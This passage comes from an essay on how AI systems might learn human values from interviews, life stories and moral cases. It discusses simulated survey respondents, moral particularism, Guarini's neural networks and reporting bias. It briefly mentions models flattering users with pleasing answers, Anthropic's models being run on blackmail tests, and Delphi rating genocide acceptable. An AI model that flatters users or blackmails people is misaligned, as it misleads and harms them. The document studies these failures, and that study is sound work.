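The interview closed a little under half the gap between the demographic simulation and people's agreement with themselves. It did no better than the survey answers, which suggests a life story isn't a uniquely good source of information about attitudes. The two together did better than either alone, so each seems to contain information the other lacks.

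News reports have often described these agents as 85% accurate. The figure comes from the first version of the study, and it means that the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. A program can score above 100% on this measure, because it can match a person's answers more often than the person does. For example, the person who picks their usual kidney patient 86% of the time agrees with themselves on 76% of pairs of occasions. A program that always named their usual choice would be right 86% of the time, so it would score 113%.

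Results for behaviour were weaker. Participants played economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. In the first version, the agents' choices correlated with the participants' at 0.66, after a similar adjustment for people's own consistency, and agents that had the interview showed no clear advantage. An intermediate version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, still listed behaviour in the games among the outcomes the agents could predict. In the latest version, Park and colleagues report that interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices with money at stake. These findings are compatible, because an agent may predict a person's choices moderately well from knowing how people generally play and gain nothing more from a two-hour interview with that person.

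The agents also played more rationally than people do, and neither richer information nor fine-tuning corrected this. Agents built from demographic facts portrayed people's views as more uniform and more neatly divided along ideological lines than they are, but adding the interview and survey answers closed about half of the typical gap.

If these results apply to the nurse, her life story would help a model predict how she would answer a survey about lying to patients, but might add little to a prediction of what she would say at a patient's bedside. The results may not apply, because her interview was about her work, whereas most of what people talk about in a life story has little to do with dividing money with an anonymous stranger.

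### Backstories and digital twins

Interviewing a thousand people is expensive, so some researchers have language models invent the life stories. In the Anthology method, Suhong Moon and colleagues (2024) had a model answer an open question about itself thousands of times, with each answer reading like a different person's backstory. They matched these stories to real survey respondents with similar demographics, then had the model continue each story by answering the survey. Compared with simpler prompts, this brought the simulated answers up to 18% closer to the distribution of real answers and made them up to 27% more consistent.

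To the extent that Anthology's invented stories work, they do so because the model was trained on many accounts by people with similar backgrounds and can roughly predict what such people tend to say. The test measures how closely a simulated group resembles a real one, so the method could pass while being wrong about every individual.

Tests on individuals have had weaker results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, for participants who had each answered around 500 survey questions. In 19 new studies, they compared the twins' answers with the participants' on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The detailed information helped somewhat with ranking people but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.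 The twins' answers also varied less than the participants', and predictions were better for educated, well-off and politically moderate participants.

A correlation of 0.2 can coexist with fairly high accuracy. If nine nurses in ten say that honesty matters to them, a twin that always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time but will always get the tenth nurse wrong. Park's comparison with demographic facts partly guards against this. Peng's weaker result shows that having a lot of information about someone doesn't guarantee an accurate twin. It doesn't show that life stories are useless, because the two projects asked about different things and used different information, and Peng's twins were given no life stories.

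*Position* (2025), which defends research with simulated people, acknowledges that a simulation can look accurate even if its mechanism isn't humanlike, and that its accuracy may not extend to unfamiliar situations. Moral decisions are often unfamiliar. The paper also raises the concern that models produce answers that please the user. It recommends asking a model to predict a person's answer as an expert would, rather than to play that person. This advice suits value learning too, since an expert doesn't have to believe a flattering reason to say that the nurse would probably give it.

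### Predicting a person and learning what they endorse

These studies count different things as success, so a good result in one is not always progress on the aim of another.

| Study | How the researchers judged the result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Whether people made the same choice on another day | The consistency of a person's choices |
| Keswani and colleagues | By sorting the reasons that participants gave | How people say they decide, including what they revised on reflection |
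| Klingefjord and colleagues | Whether participants accepted the cards and called a change of values wiser | Endorsement, soon after a chatbot's help |
| Park and colleagues | How well agents matched survey answers and choices in games | Prediction of individuals, and of patterns across the sample |
| Moon and colleagues (Anthology) | How well simulated answers matched a population's | Prediction of groups |
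| Peng and colleagues | How well twins matched the people they copied | Prediction of individuals |

A model could perfectly predict what the nurse says and does without learning what she endorses. It would forecast the comforting lie, the kind reason she gave for it, and her regret thirty years later, but a designer still wouldn't know which of these to build into a chatbot for the ward. A model could also learn from her memoir that she now thinks she should have rung the son, and still wrongly predict what she would do at the end of a double shift.

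A polling company that wants to know how nurses will answer a question only needs to predict their answers. A system that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf also needs to reflect what that person endorses, because few people would want an assistant that reproduced the choices they make when exhausted. Only moral graph elicitation was designed to collect endorsements, and it collected them once, within the same sitting. Researchers could measure endorsement better by returning to participants months later, showing them their original answers alongside some they hadn't given, and asking which ones they still stood by.

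### Whether a life is a story

Several philosophers have argued that you can't understand a person's values without knowing the story of their life. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a man who may equally truly be said to be digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter and pleasing his wife. To know which of these explains the digging, an observer has to know what the man intends and how that intention fits into a longer history, perhaps of the garden or the marriage. If he is digging mainly to please his wife, he would stop as soon as she asked him to come inside.

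MacIntyre extends this to whole lives. He thinks a life has the unity of a quest for what is good, and that people can work out what to do only when they know which stories they are part of. He also thinks people live their stories before they tell them, so those who tell them honestly describe a pattern that was already there. Nobody is the sole author of their own story, because other people's stories limit and alter it, so the nurse's son, who is part of the nurse's story, may tell it differently.

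Charles Taylor, whose account of values underlies the moral graph, connects narrative with "strong evaluation", which means judging which desires are worth having. Someone who refuses to act out of spite because it would be contemptible is making such a judgement, whereas choosing a holiday in the north over one in the south may be only a matter of taste. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor argues that people understand where they stand in relation to their standards for judging desires partly by seeing how they got there and where they are heading. When the retired nurse says that after that man she always rang the family first, she describes her habit and how she came to it.

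Taylor also holds that putting a value into words can change it. If so, a participant may leave an interview with a clearer and slightly different value, which could explain some of the changes of mind in the kidney interviews. Such changes could help researchers learn what people endorse, provided that the new wording comes from the participant and not the chatbot.

Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) rejects both the psychological claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that a good life requires them to. People he calls Diachronic think of themselves as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Those he calls Episodic remember their past but don't feel that their present self was there. Strawson considers himself Episodic and suggests that Montaigne was too. He sees no reason to think such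 people are less moral or live less full lives.

A defender can reply that narrative only means connecting what one does with what came before and what one expects next. Strawson answers that this makes the claim trivial, since making coffee would then count as a narrative. He adds that telling one's story can harm self-knowledge, because people tend to smooth and improve the story each time they retell it. Defenders such as Marya Schechtman have looked for a middle position, in which a person's past shapes how they experience the present even if they never compose an autobiography.

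The dispute matters for who ends up in the data, because a collection of only memoirs would probably include few Episodic people. In a life story interview, an Episodic nurse might divide her career into chapters that meant nothing to her because the interviewer asked for them, and a model would learn that pattern. She might give better evidence by describing several difficult evenings separately, with her reasons for what she did on each.

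In the first version of Park's study, the researchers had a language model reduce each interview to bullet points, which removed the person's own way of telling it but kept most of the facts. Agents given the bullet points reached 83% of participants' self-agreement on attitudes, compared with 85% for agents given the full transcripts. The way people told their stories therefore added very little to the facts for predicting survey answers. This result is consistent with MacIntyre and Taylor's claim that narrative explains why people act and what they are aiming at, since attitude surveys don't measure either. Researchers could test the claim by having one model explain a participant's past decisions from the full story and another from the bullet points, then asking the participant which explanation was right.

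## Whether moral judgement can be learned from cases without principles

Some participants in the kidney interviews gave one fact about a patient more or less weight depending on another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that any reason can depend on the rest of the case in this way, and that moral thought therefore doesn't need principles. If he is right, a machine might learn from cases without extracting rules from them, but what mattered in one case might not matter in the next.

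### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's premise is holism about reasons. He explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all. His first example is about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to think it is red.

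Dancy finds the same variation in reasons for action. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Jackson (2016) recounts another of Dancy's examples, in which you have a reason to return a book because you borrowed it, until you learn that it was stolen. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently from other reasons.

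The nurse's remark about the phone line would calm the patient. If he has a day left and nobody can reach his son, that counts in favour of saying it. If he has six months left and only his unease would make him ring his son, calming him is what is wrong with the remark. An opponent of holism could reply that the comfort still counts in its favour, but the lost phone call outweighs it. Both accounts imply that she shouldn't make the remark in the second case, so a learner that has only the verdicts on these two cases can't determine which account is correct.

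Dancy also distinguishes reasons from enabling conditions, which a reason needs in order to count. A promise gives you a reason to do what you promised, but it might not if somebody had forced you to make it. The absence of force is an enabling condition rather than a second reason to keep the promise. People explaining what they did usually mention the reason and omit the enabling conditions. The nurse, for example, wrote that her patient had a day or two left, but didn't mention that he was in his right mind or that he had never asked her to tell him the truth however painful it was.

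### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose a hospice asks all its patients on arrival whether they want to hear any bad news about their families or be spared it. A patient's son hasn't called, and the nurse has to decide whether to tell him. Let t be 1 if she tells him and 0 if she says nothing, and let s be 1 if he asked to be spared and 0 if he asked to hear everything. A linear model gives her conduct the score

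w₀ + w₁t + w₂s

and classifies it as acceptable if the score is above zero. The table compares one such model with a model that also has an interaction term, which multiplies the two features together.

| What he asked for | What she does | t | s | Verdict | −1 + 2t + 2s | −1 + 2t + 2s − 4ts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hear everything | Says nothing | 0 | 0 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| To hear everything | Tells him | 1 | 0 | Acceptable | 1 | 1 |
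| To be spared | Says nothing | 0 | 1 | Acceptable | 1 | 1 |
| To be spared | Tells him | 1 | 1 | Wrong | 3 | −1 |

The linear model gets the last case wrong, and no other choice of weights would get all four right. The two acceptable cases require w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ to be above zero, so their sum, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, must also be above zero. The two wrong cases require w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ to be below zero, but these add up to the same sum, which can't be both above and below zero.

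The interaction term solves the problem by letting the same act count for or against an option. Telling the patient adds two points if he asked to hear everything and subtracts two if he asked not to be told. Neural networks, including reward models, can represent such interactions, so holism is no obstacle to using them.

But fitting old cases doesn't guarantee correct answers in new ones. There are 16 ways to assign "acceptable" and "wrong" to these four cases. A linear model can reproduce 14 of them, and a model with the interaction term can reproduce all 16, including assignments that make no moral sense. The second model's fit to the table is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about patients' wishes. With 20 yes-or-no features, a model that allowed every interaction would have 1,048,576 weights, far more than the number of cases any hospice has.

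Suppose a patient who asked to be spared bad news must decide tomorrow whether to leave his son the house. The model classifies telling him as wrong because it has no feature for the decision about the house. Adding one wouldn't be enough, since the four old cases contain no evidence about its weight or how it interacts with the patient's request. The learner needs more cases, or an assumption about which facts are likely to change how much other facts matter.

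### Holism with principles

The formula with the interaction term is itself a rule, and it covers all four cases. So a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and still follow a rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, make this objection to Dancy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They suggest that Kant was a holist of this kind. On their reading, he thought the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when the act is consistent with his supreme moral principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

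The table also fits a simpler rule, which is to do as the patient asked. A model with a feature for respecting his wishes could give that feature a fixed weight and would need no interaction term. Whether a reason seems to count for an action in one case and against it in another can therefore depend on the vocabulary used to describe the cases.

Dancy answers that principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents", since nothing about reasons requires them to follow a pattern. He also objects to saving a principle by adding exceptions, as when "keep your promises" becomes "keep promises that nobody forced you to make and that aren't promises to do something immoral". He thinks the longer statement no longer gives a reason for keeping a promise, and only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it. That guarantee would be enough for a machine that only has to predict verdicts,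 if anyone could list all the exceptions.

### McDowell on virtue and rules

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no set of rules could capture a virtuous person's moral outlook. Suppose someone who reliably sees what kindness requires tries to write down her outlook as rules. However carefully she writes them, she will eventually meet a case in which following them mechanically seems wrong to her, even if she hasn't changed her mind since writing them. On McDowell's account, she knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

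Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, explain that McDowell rejects the idea that acting consistently means following a rule. This idea supports the objection that someone who judges without principles can't be acting rationally, since acting rationally requires consistency. McDowell considers the idea a prejudice, which he thinks Wittgenstein exposed. In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the expected numbers up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's idea of "the same" and his own. A further rule wouldn't help, because he could misunderstand that too. McDowell thinks that consistency, even in arithmetic, rests only on the agreement about how to go on among people who share a training and a sense of what is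 similar.

The model that fitted four cases is in the pupil's position. Its answers have matched its teachers' so far, but which cases it treats as similar depends on its design and training data instead of a human upbringing. Its answers could therefore differ from theirs in a case that nobody thought to include. However, McDowell's argument isn't an objection to neural networks, since a network doesn't need anyone to write its rules in words. McKeever and Ridge also point out that if such an argument succeeds, it applies to every concept, not only moral ones. Machines have learned to apply many concepts that nobody can fully define, so the argument gives no special reason to expect failure in ethics.

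Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that an artificial system can't have practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it, even if it learned from examples, because practical wisdom depends on neither rules nor generalisations. But they make this independence from rules and generalisations part of the definition of practical wisdom, so a machine could fall short of their definition and still give good advice to a nurse caring for a dying man.

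### The argument from patterns

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) start from the way new facts change people's judgements. You learn that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then you hear that breaking it saved a life, and you decide it was right. Then you hear that many more people died as a result, and you think it was wrong again. Dancy could have used the same example, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith think a pattern must lie behind such changes.

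Their argument concerns how people learn moral terms. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong, then applies the words to acts that nobody has discussed with her. Other people usually understand her and often agree. If the acts people call wrong had nothing in common beyond the word, she would have had nothing to learn from the examples, and her next use of it would be a guess. So the descriptive facts, which people can state without moral terms, must contain a pattern that she has picked up. The same reasoning applies to a machine that successfully predicts verdicts on cases it has never seen.

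Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts the challenge but denies that the similarities between instances must be ones that only a believer in principles could accept. His encyclopedia entry compares moral concepts with the word "and". A competent speaker understands it in "two and two make four", in "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child who should be in bed. Dancy thinks these uses have no common core, and that speakers learn a range of things the word can do, which helps them understand new uses. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows the various differences it can make to what one should do.

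The comparison shows that learning from varied examples doesn't require a single definition, but it doesn't rule out a pattern in those examples. Linguists would look for one in the uses of "and". McKeever and Ridge note that people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar follows rules they couldn't state.

Some particularists reply that the acts a moral term applies to do share a pattern, but only people with moral concepts can see it. On this view morality is shapeless, meaning that those acts share nothing that can be described without moral terms. Jackson and his co-authors object that a word must apply because of how things are. *Shapelessness and predication* defends the view against this objection but doesn't claim to prove the view true.

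Machine learning from text doesn't settle the dispute. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier did well on unseen sentences, so the sentences must contain some pattern. But people seldom describe conduct in morally neutral words. They write that a boy "bullied" his sister or "bragged" about his bicycle, and a classifier can learn to associate such words with disapproval. A better test would be to remove every such word before training, for example by describing who did what to whom and what happened next. Success would be evidence of a pattern in the descriptive facts, though failure might mean only that the descriptions left out too much.

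### What a reliable judge must know

McKeever and Ridge base their defence of principles on practical wisdom, which they understand as the ability to judge correctly across a full range of new situations. They argue that nobody could have this ability if any fact might become a reason, or stop being one, for any cause. A wise person can judge new situations correctly because only a limited number of considerations matter, and only a limited number of conditions affect whether they do. They think knowledge of a single case presupposes a default principle, such as that a lie is wrong unless something about the situation keeps it from being wrong. Full practical wisdom presupposes a complete set of principles without exceptions, even if the wise person grasps them only implicitly.

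Critics reply that nobody is that wise. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, finds the argument unconvincing and offers an explanation of how people can know what is right in particular cases without principles. Others see moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. This would describe human judges well enough, but such failures are more worrying in a machine that thousands of people consult about situations its developers never imagined.

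In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) complain that particularism is extremely permissive about what could be a reason. If everything depends on context, it is hard to say why a patient's pain is more likely to be a reason than the colour of his curtains. Dancy can answer that some features have a default status. Pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, whereas any relevance of the curtains' colour would need explaining.

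A learner could use defaults whether or not they count as principles. Instead of treating all 1,048,576 weights as equally likely to matter, it could assume that most interactions are zero and that a feature such as pain usually counts in the same direction, and require strong evidence for exceptions. It would then need far fewer cases, but it would be slow to learn a real exception that appeared only once or twice.

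### A neural network for killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Paul Churchland makes a similar case in *Rules*, arguing that moral knowledge is more like a pianist's or an athlete's skill than a list of instructions, and that no living creature could search such a list fast enough. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested the idea by training small networks on moral cases.

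Guarini (2013) describes a network with 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units hold a copy of the hidden units' previous values, which gives the network a short-term memory. It receives each case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with some combination of six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge, self-defence or saving many innocent people. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, then tested it on another 267.

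Training worked much better when he gave the network a verdict on the case so far after each phrase, instead of only at the end. Some networks that couldn't learn from complete cases alone succeeded with this method. The method resembles the example of the broken promise, in which each new fact can change the verdict.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases. Some came from a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared disconnecting yourself with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini had trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing for the same purpose. The network classified a case of such killing as impermissible, but the pattern of activity in the hidden units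 for that case was closer to the patterns for the permissible cases. Guarini had given the network no information about which cases were similar, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

Guarini wanted to know whether "killing to escape a burden" worked as an indivisible whole, as a very strong form of holism would have it, or whether each part contributed separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no further details, as impermissible, although he had not trained it directly on such cases. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input but kept the motive of escaping a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. In general, killing and revenge moved the internal representation towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relief from suffering moved it towards the permissible side.

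Guarini concluded that the network was following contributory standards, though nobody had programmed them in. A contributory standard says that a feature counts for or against an act without settling the overall verdict. In the weak form he prefers, the feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary with the case. Planning a killing in advance usually makes it worse, for instance, but planning how to limit killing in a war of self-defence might make it less bad. On this view, reasons can depend on context, though less than Dancy claims.

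These results show that a network can learn from cases and still end up with something like principles, so training a network doesn't by itself avoid them. They don't show that morality has contributory standards, because the verdicts Guarini supplied seem to fit standards on which killing always counts against an act, and the network may just have recovered those standards. A similar network could also learn the hospice table, in which telling the patient counts in favour in some cases and against in others, so what a network learns about holism depends on the verdicts it is given.

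In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) also doubts whether Dancy can explain why one case seems more similar to a second than to a third. Guarini thinks contributory standards can explain this by identifying the respects in which cases are alike. He adds that such standards must be surveyable, meaning short enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. A person couldn't use a standard that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes, though he notes that computers run programs of about that length, or 200 million lines. This suggests a possible compromise between the two sides, in which moral verdicts have a pattern that is too long for people to write down or follow. A machine might use such a pattern well, but people couldn't read it to check for mistakes.

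### Harman and transduction

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman found support for particularism in statistics. In "Moral Particularism and Transduction" (2005), he asked whether someone can be justified in judging a new case without first accepting a general principle, even unconsciously. He drew on the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who distinguished two ways of learning from examples. In induction, a learner uses old cases to find a rule for all possible cases, then applies it to new ones. In transduction, the learner goes directly from the old cases to judgements about the particular new cases it has been given. Vapnik reasoned that a learner with limited evidence shouldn't try to solve a harder problem than it needs to.

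Transduction can also use information in the new cases before anyone has judged them. Suppose a committee has excused a comforting lie to a patient with 2 days to live and condemned one to a patient with 60. A simple inductive learner might put the boundary halfway, at 31 days, and classify a lie to a patient with 25 days left as excusable. A transductive learner starts with the whole batch of new patients, who have 1, 3, 4, 25, 30, 40 and 50 days left. The widest gap is between 4 and 25, so if the learner assumes that cases close together deserve the same verdict, it will group the patient who has 25 days with the one who had 60, and classify the lie as wrong. It doesn't need a verdict for a patient with 12 days left, because the batch doesn't include one.

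Harman argued that it can be reasonable to judge cases in this way because transductive methods can do better than induction. His argument concerns how a judge may reach a verdict and leaves open whether right acts follow a pattern. A transductive learner still depends on some regularity, since its method works only if similar cases tend to deserve similar verdicts. It also needs a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can determine the verdict, as it did with the hospice committee's two precedents.

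More strangely, the learner's result for one patient can depend on the other new patients. If the others had 8, 14 and 20 days left, the widest gap would fall between 25 and 60, and the learner would classify the lie to the patient with 25 days left as excusable, although nothing about him had changed. He might reasonably object that whether a nurse may lie to him shouldn't depend on who else is on the list, even if one could say that the other patients are only evidence about where the boundary lies. Chen and Zhang's precedent-based program avoids this problem because it doesn't use the other new cases.

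### Whether moral truths hang together

Language models learn from incomplete and often inaccurate text, and some people hope the models can repair its faults by reasoning. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things form a connected "web of truth" into which lies don't fit. Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, calls this property systematicity. Truths are systematic if they don't contradict each other and if they support each other, so that you can infer some of them from the rest.

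He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Somebody who knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out, without being told, that it isn't in the right-hand column. Systematic truths also expose errors. A detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story may catch them when it conflicts with something she has established independently.

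A model could check the nurse's remark about the phone line in this way. If the ward received other calls that evening, the model could infer that the line was working and that her remark was false. Whether she should have said it may be harder to infer. Queloz argues that truths about values are largely asystematic, drawing on philosophers who believe that there are many separate values, which need not form a coherent whole. A model might know every argument for honesty and for comfort and still be unable to infer which should take priority at this bedside. It would then be harder for models to go beyond their training data in ethics than in geography. Queloz concludes that people should rely on them less for practical decisions, where human agency has a larger role.

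If he is right about values, the argument limits how far we can infer unknown moral truths from known ones. It has less force against a model that judges new cases by comparing them with similar ones, because this requires only that similar cases call for similar judgements. A model could judge most hospice cases well without any theory that connected them with tax evasion or war. It would be less reliable in a new kind of case, where it had few similar cases for comparison and couldn't work out the answer from principles either.

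Testing the claim is difficult because a model can be systematic without being right. Anthropic's models applied lessons from advice about other people's dilemmas to the blackmail tests. This is evidence that a model can extend one company's written account of good conduct, but not that the values of everyone who has written about a moral decision form a system that a model could complete.

### What particularism implies for the training material

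Case narratives are most valuable if particularism is true, because the details that a summary leaves out may determine whether something counts as a reason. But a machine couldn't deduce its next verdict from past cases. Dancy thinks they show what to look out for. Someone who has seen why tact mattered on one occasion can check whether it matters on another, without assuming that it must. Jackson applies the same limit to imaginary cases. So a model trained on the nurse's story should learn to check whether a patient can still use the truth, rather than learn that comforting lies are acceptable in hospices.

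Single stories rarely show enabling conditions, since narrators seldom mention them. An interviewer could draw them out by changing one fact at a time and asking the nurse whether her reason would still hold. For example, the interviewer could ask whether it would matter if the man had a will to write, if he had asked for the truth that morning, or if the ward had found the son's number. Her answers would supply the comparisons that the learner with four cases lacked.

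Preference labels are compatible with particularism, because a reward model can represent how the moral relevance of one feature depends on others. But if raters prefer silence for one patient and candour for another, and the two patients differ in thirty respects, any one of those differences could explain the labels, as could many combinations of them. Developers could collect labels on pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, but they would have to know which respects were worth varying. Stated reasons can suggest some, even when incomplete.

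Written principles can still have a role under particularism, though a smaller one. Dancy thinks the most defensible version of the view allows that some principles may be true, and denies only that sound judgement depends on having enough of them. A developer who accepted this could still write that lying to patients is wrong by default and explain why, which would give a model some guidance about when the reason for the rule no longer applies. But the developer shouldn't expect to make the rule complete by adding more exceptions.

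Dancy also takes seriously a practical reason for keeping principles. He grants that people who want to excuse themselves can always find some difference between their own case and one where the duty is plain. A language model can produce such differences faster than anyone can check them, and it can make each one sound important. If a care home has told families that its chatbot won't lie to patients, they can at least recognise a lie. They would find it much harder to hold the chatbot to a promise that it will respond to whatever matters in each case, even if that described a good nurse more accurately.

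## Values that people act on but do not put into words

A good nurse does many things that she would never think to write down. She sits before she answers a dying man's question, and she waits if he looks at the door. These habits express what she values, but a machine that learned only from her write-ups wouldn't find them there. People leave such values out for different reasons:

- They share an assumption with everyone they are addressing. No nurse writes that she didn't take money from the patient's wallet.
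- They could describe something but don't think of it until somebody asks. The nurse may remember that the man had stopped asking about his treatment, without realising that a reader would need to know it.
- They respond through trained perception and can't explain how. She may be able to tell that a patient wants company more than an answer, but be at a loss when a student asks what gave it away.

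The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. But he added that police could draw out some of this knowledge by showing witnesses a large collection of noses, mouths and other features and asking which ones matched. Witnesses could then convey a face they couldn't describe, though they still couldn't say how they matched the features. So what people can express depends partly on how somebody asks.

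In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to state any rules for making them. Ryle argued that skill can't always consist in consulting rules, because consulting a rule is also something people can do well or badly. If doing it well always required consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin. A nurse who had memorised "be honest but gentle" would still need to know how to be gentle with a particular patient.

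In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, partly because the length of one electrical lead mattered and the people with working lasers hadn't always known that. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins calls knowledge relational if people could put it into words but haven't, perhaps because they don't know what others need to hear. Relational knowledge includes both shared assumptions and things people would say if asked. He divides other tacit knowledge into somatic knowledge, held in the body and brain, and collective knowledge, held by a community. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, while riding it in traffic is collective, because a cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect of each other. Collins thought people could acquire collective knowledge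 only by living among those who have it, and that nobody knew how to give it to a machine. A sense of when comfort becomes condescension is probably collective, since it varies between places and generations.

### What everyone already knows

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that how often people write about an event can be a poor guide to how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The phrase "was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias. They explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more, and partly by people's preference for interesting subjects.

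The bias could give a machine a strange picture of a hospice. Suppose nurses lie on 2% of the evenings when a patient asks a hard question, and that they write up half of those evenings but only one in 200 of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The share of write-ups that contain a lie is then

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.67

A learner that assumed the write-ups were representative would conclude that nurses usually lie. To work out how often they actually lie, it would need to know that nurses are a hundred times as likely to write up a lie as an honest answer. It couldn't learn this from the write-ups alone, but it could from the ward's log if the log recorded every answer.

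The bias is also useful, however, for learning values. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people tend to mention what they value even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. What people write about is therefore better evidence of what they care about than of what usually happens. But a learner may mistake silence for indifference, when some things go unmentioned because everyone takes their importance for granted.

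Unstated knowledge can also leave indirect traces. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. People reveal moral expectations in the same way. If a daughter writes that the doctor told her father the results "without even sitting down", she implies that doctors ought to sit down when they give such news. One remark like this might reflect only her own taste, but a thousand similar remarks from different families would be good evidence of a norm that none of them had stated.

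This method works best for norms that people sometimes break. A rule that hardly anyone breaks produces few complaints, which may be why Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. The method recovers what a community shares, so it can't supply a detail that only one nurse knew about a patient.

Training on more text doesn't always make up for what people leave unsaid. Earlier work had found that small language models exaggerated reporting bias, the distortion caused by what writers leave out. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers rarely mention, and found that very large models overcame some of this bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found less improvement in models that learn from images and their captions.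 Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture or what happened just before it, and making one family of models larger and giving it more data hardly helped with either.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because a black shoe and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can combine what it learned from each, whereas "before a game" looks quite different from "before an exam". Many values are probably more like "before" than "black", since kindness to a dying man may look nothing like kindness to a student. This is only an analogy, though, and their experiments used pictures. Some of the commercial models they tested did fairly well, and those were already old.

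Kamath and colleagues collected captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions and counted how many captions contained each kind of information. Asking people directly made a large difference to the counts.

| What the instructions asked for | Positions | Counts | What is absent | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Counts and positions, among other details | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
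| All four kinds of information | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

When asked for longer captions, people mostly wrote more about what they already tended to mention. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, so a developer who generates stories about hospices shouldn't assume the stories contain what human narrators leave out. Asking for the missing information by name worked best, but an interviewer can do that only if they already suspect what is missing.

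### Taking an expert back through one incident

The critical decision method helps interviewers find out what is missing without knowing it in advance. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it with commanders of firefighting crews. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe how it works:

1. The expert chooses a real incident in which experience mattered, usually from the previous three months.
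2. The expert tells the whole story, with as little interruption as possible.
3. The interviewer works out a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see or knew at each point. The expert often draws a map as well.
4. The interviewer asks about every moment when the expert's understanding of the situation changed, including which cues changed it and what the expert then expected.
5. At each point where somebody might have acted differently, the interviewer asks about the alternatives, including those that a less experienced person might have chosen.

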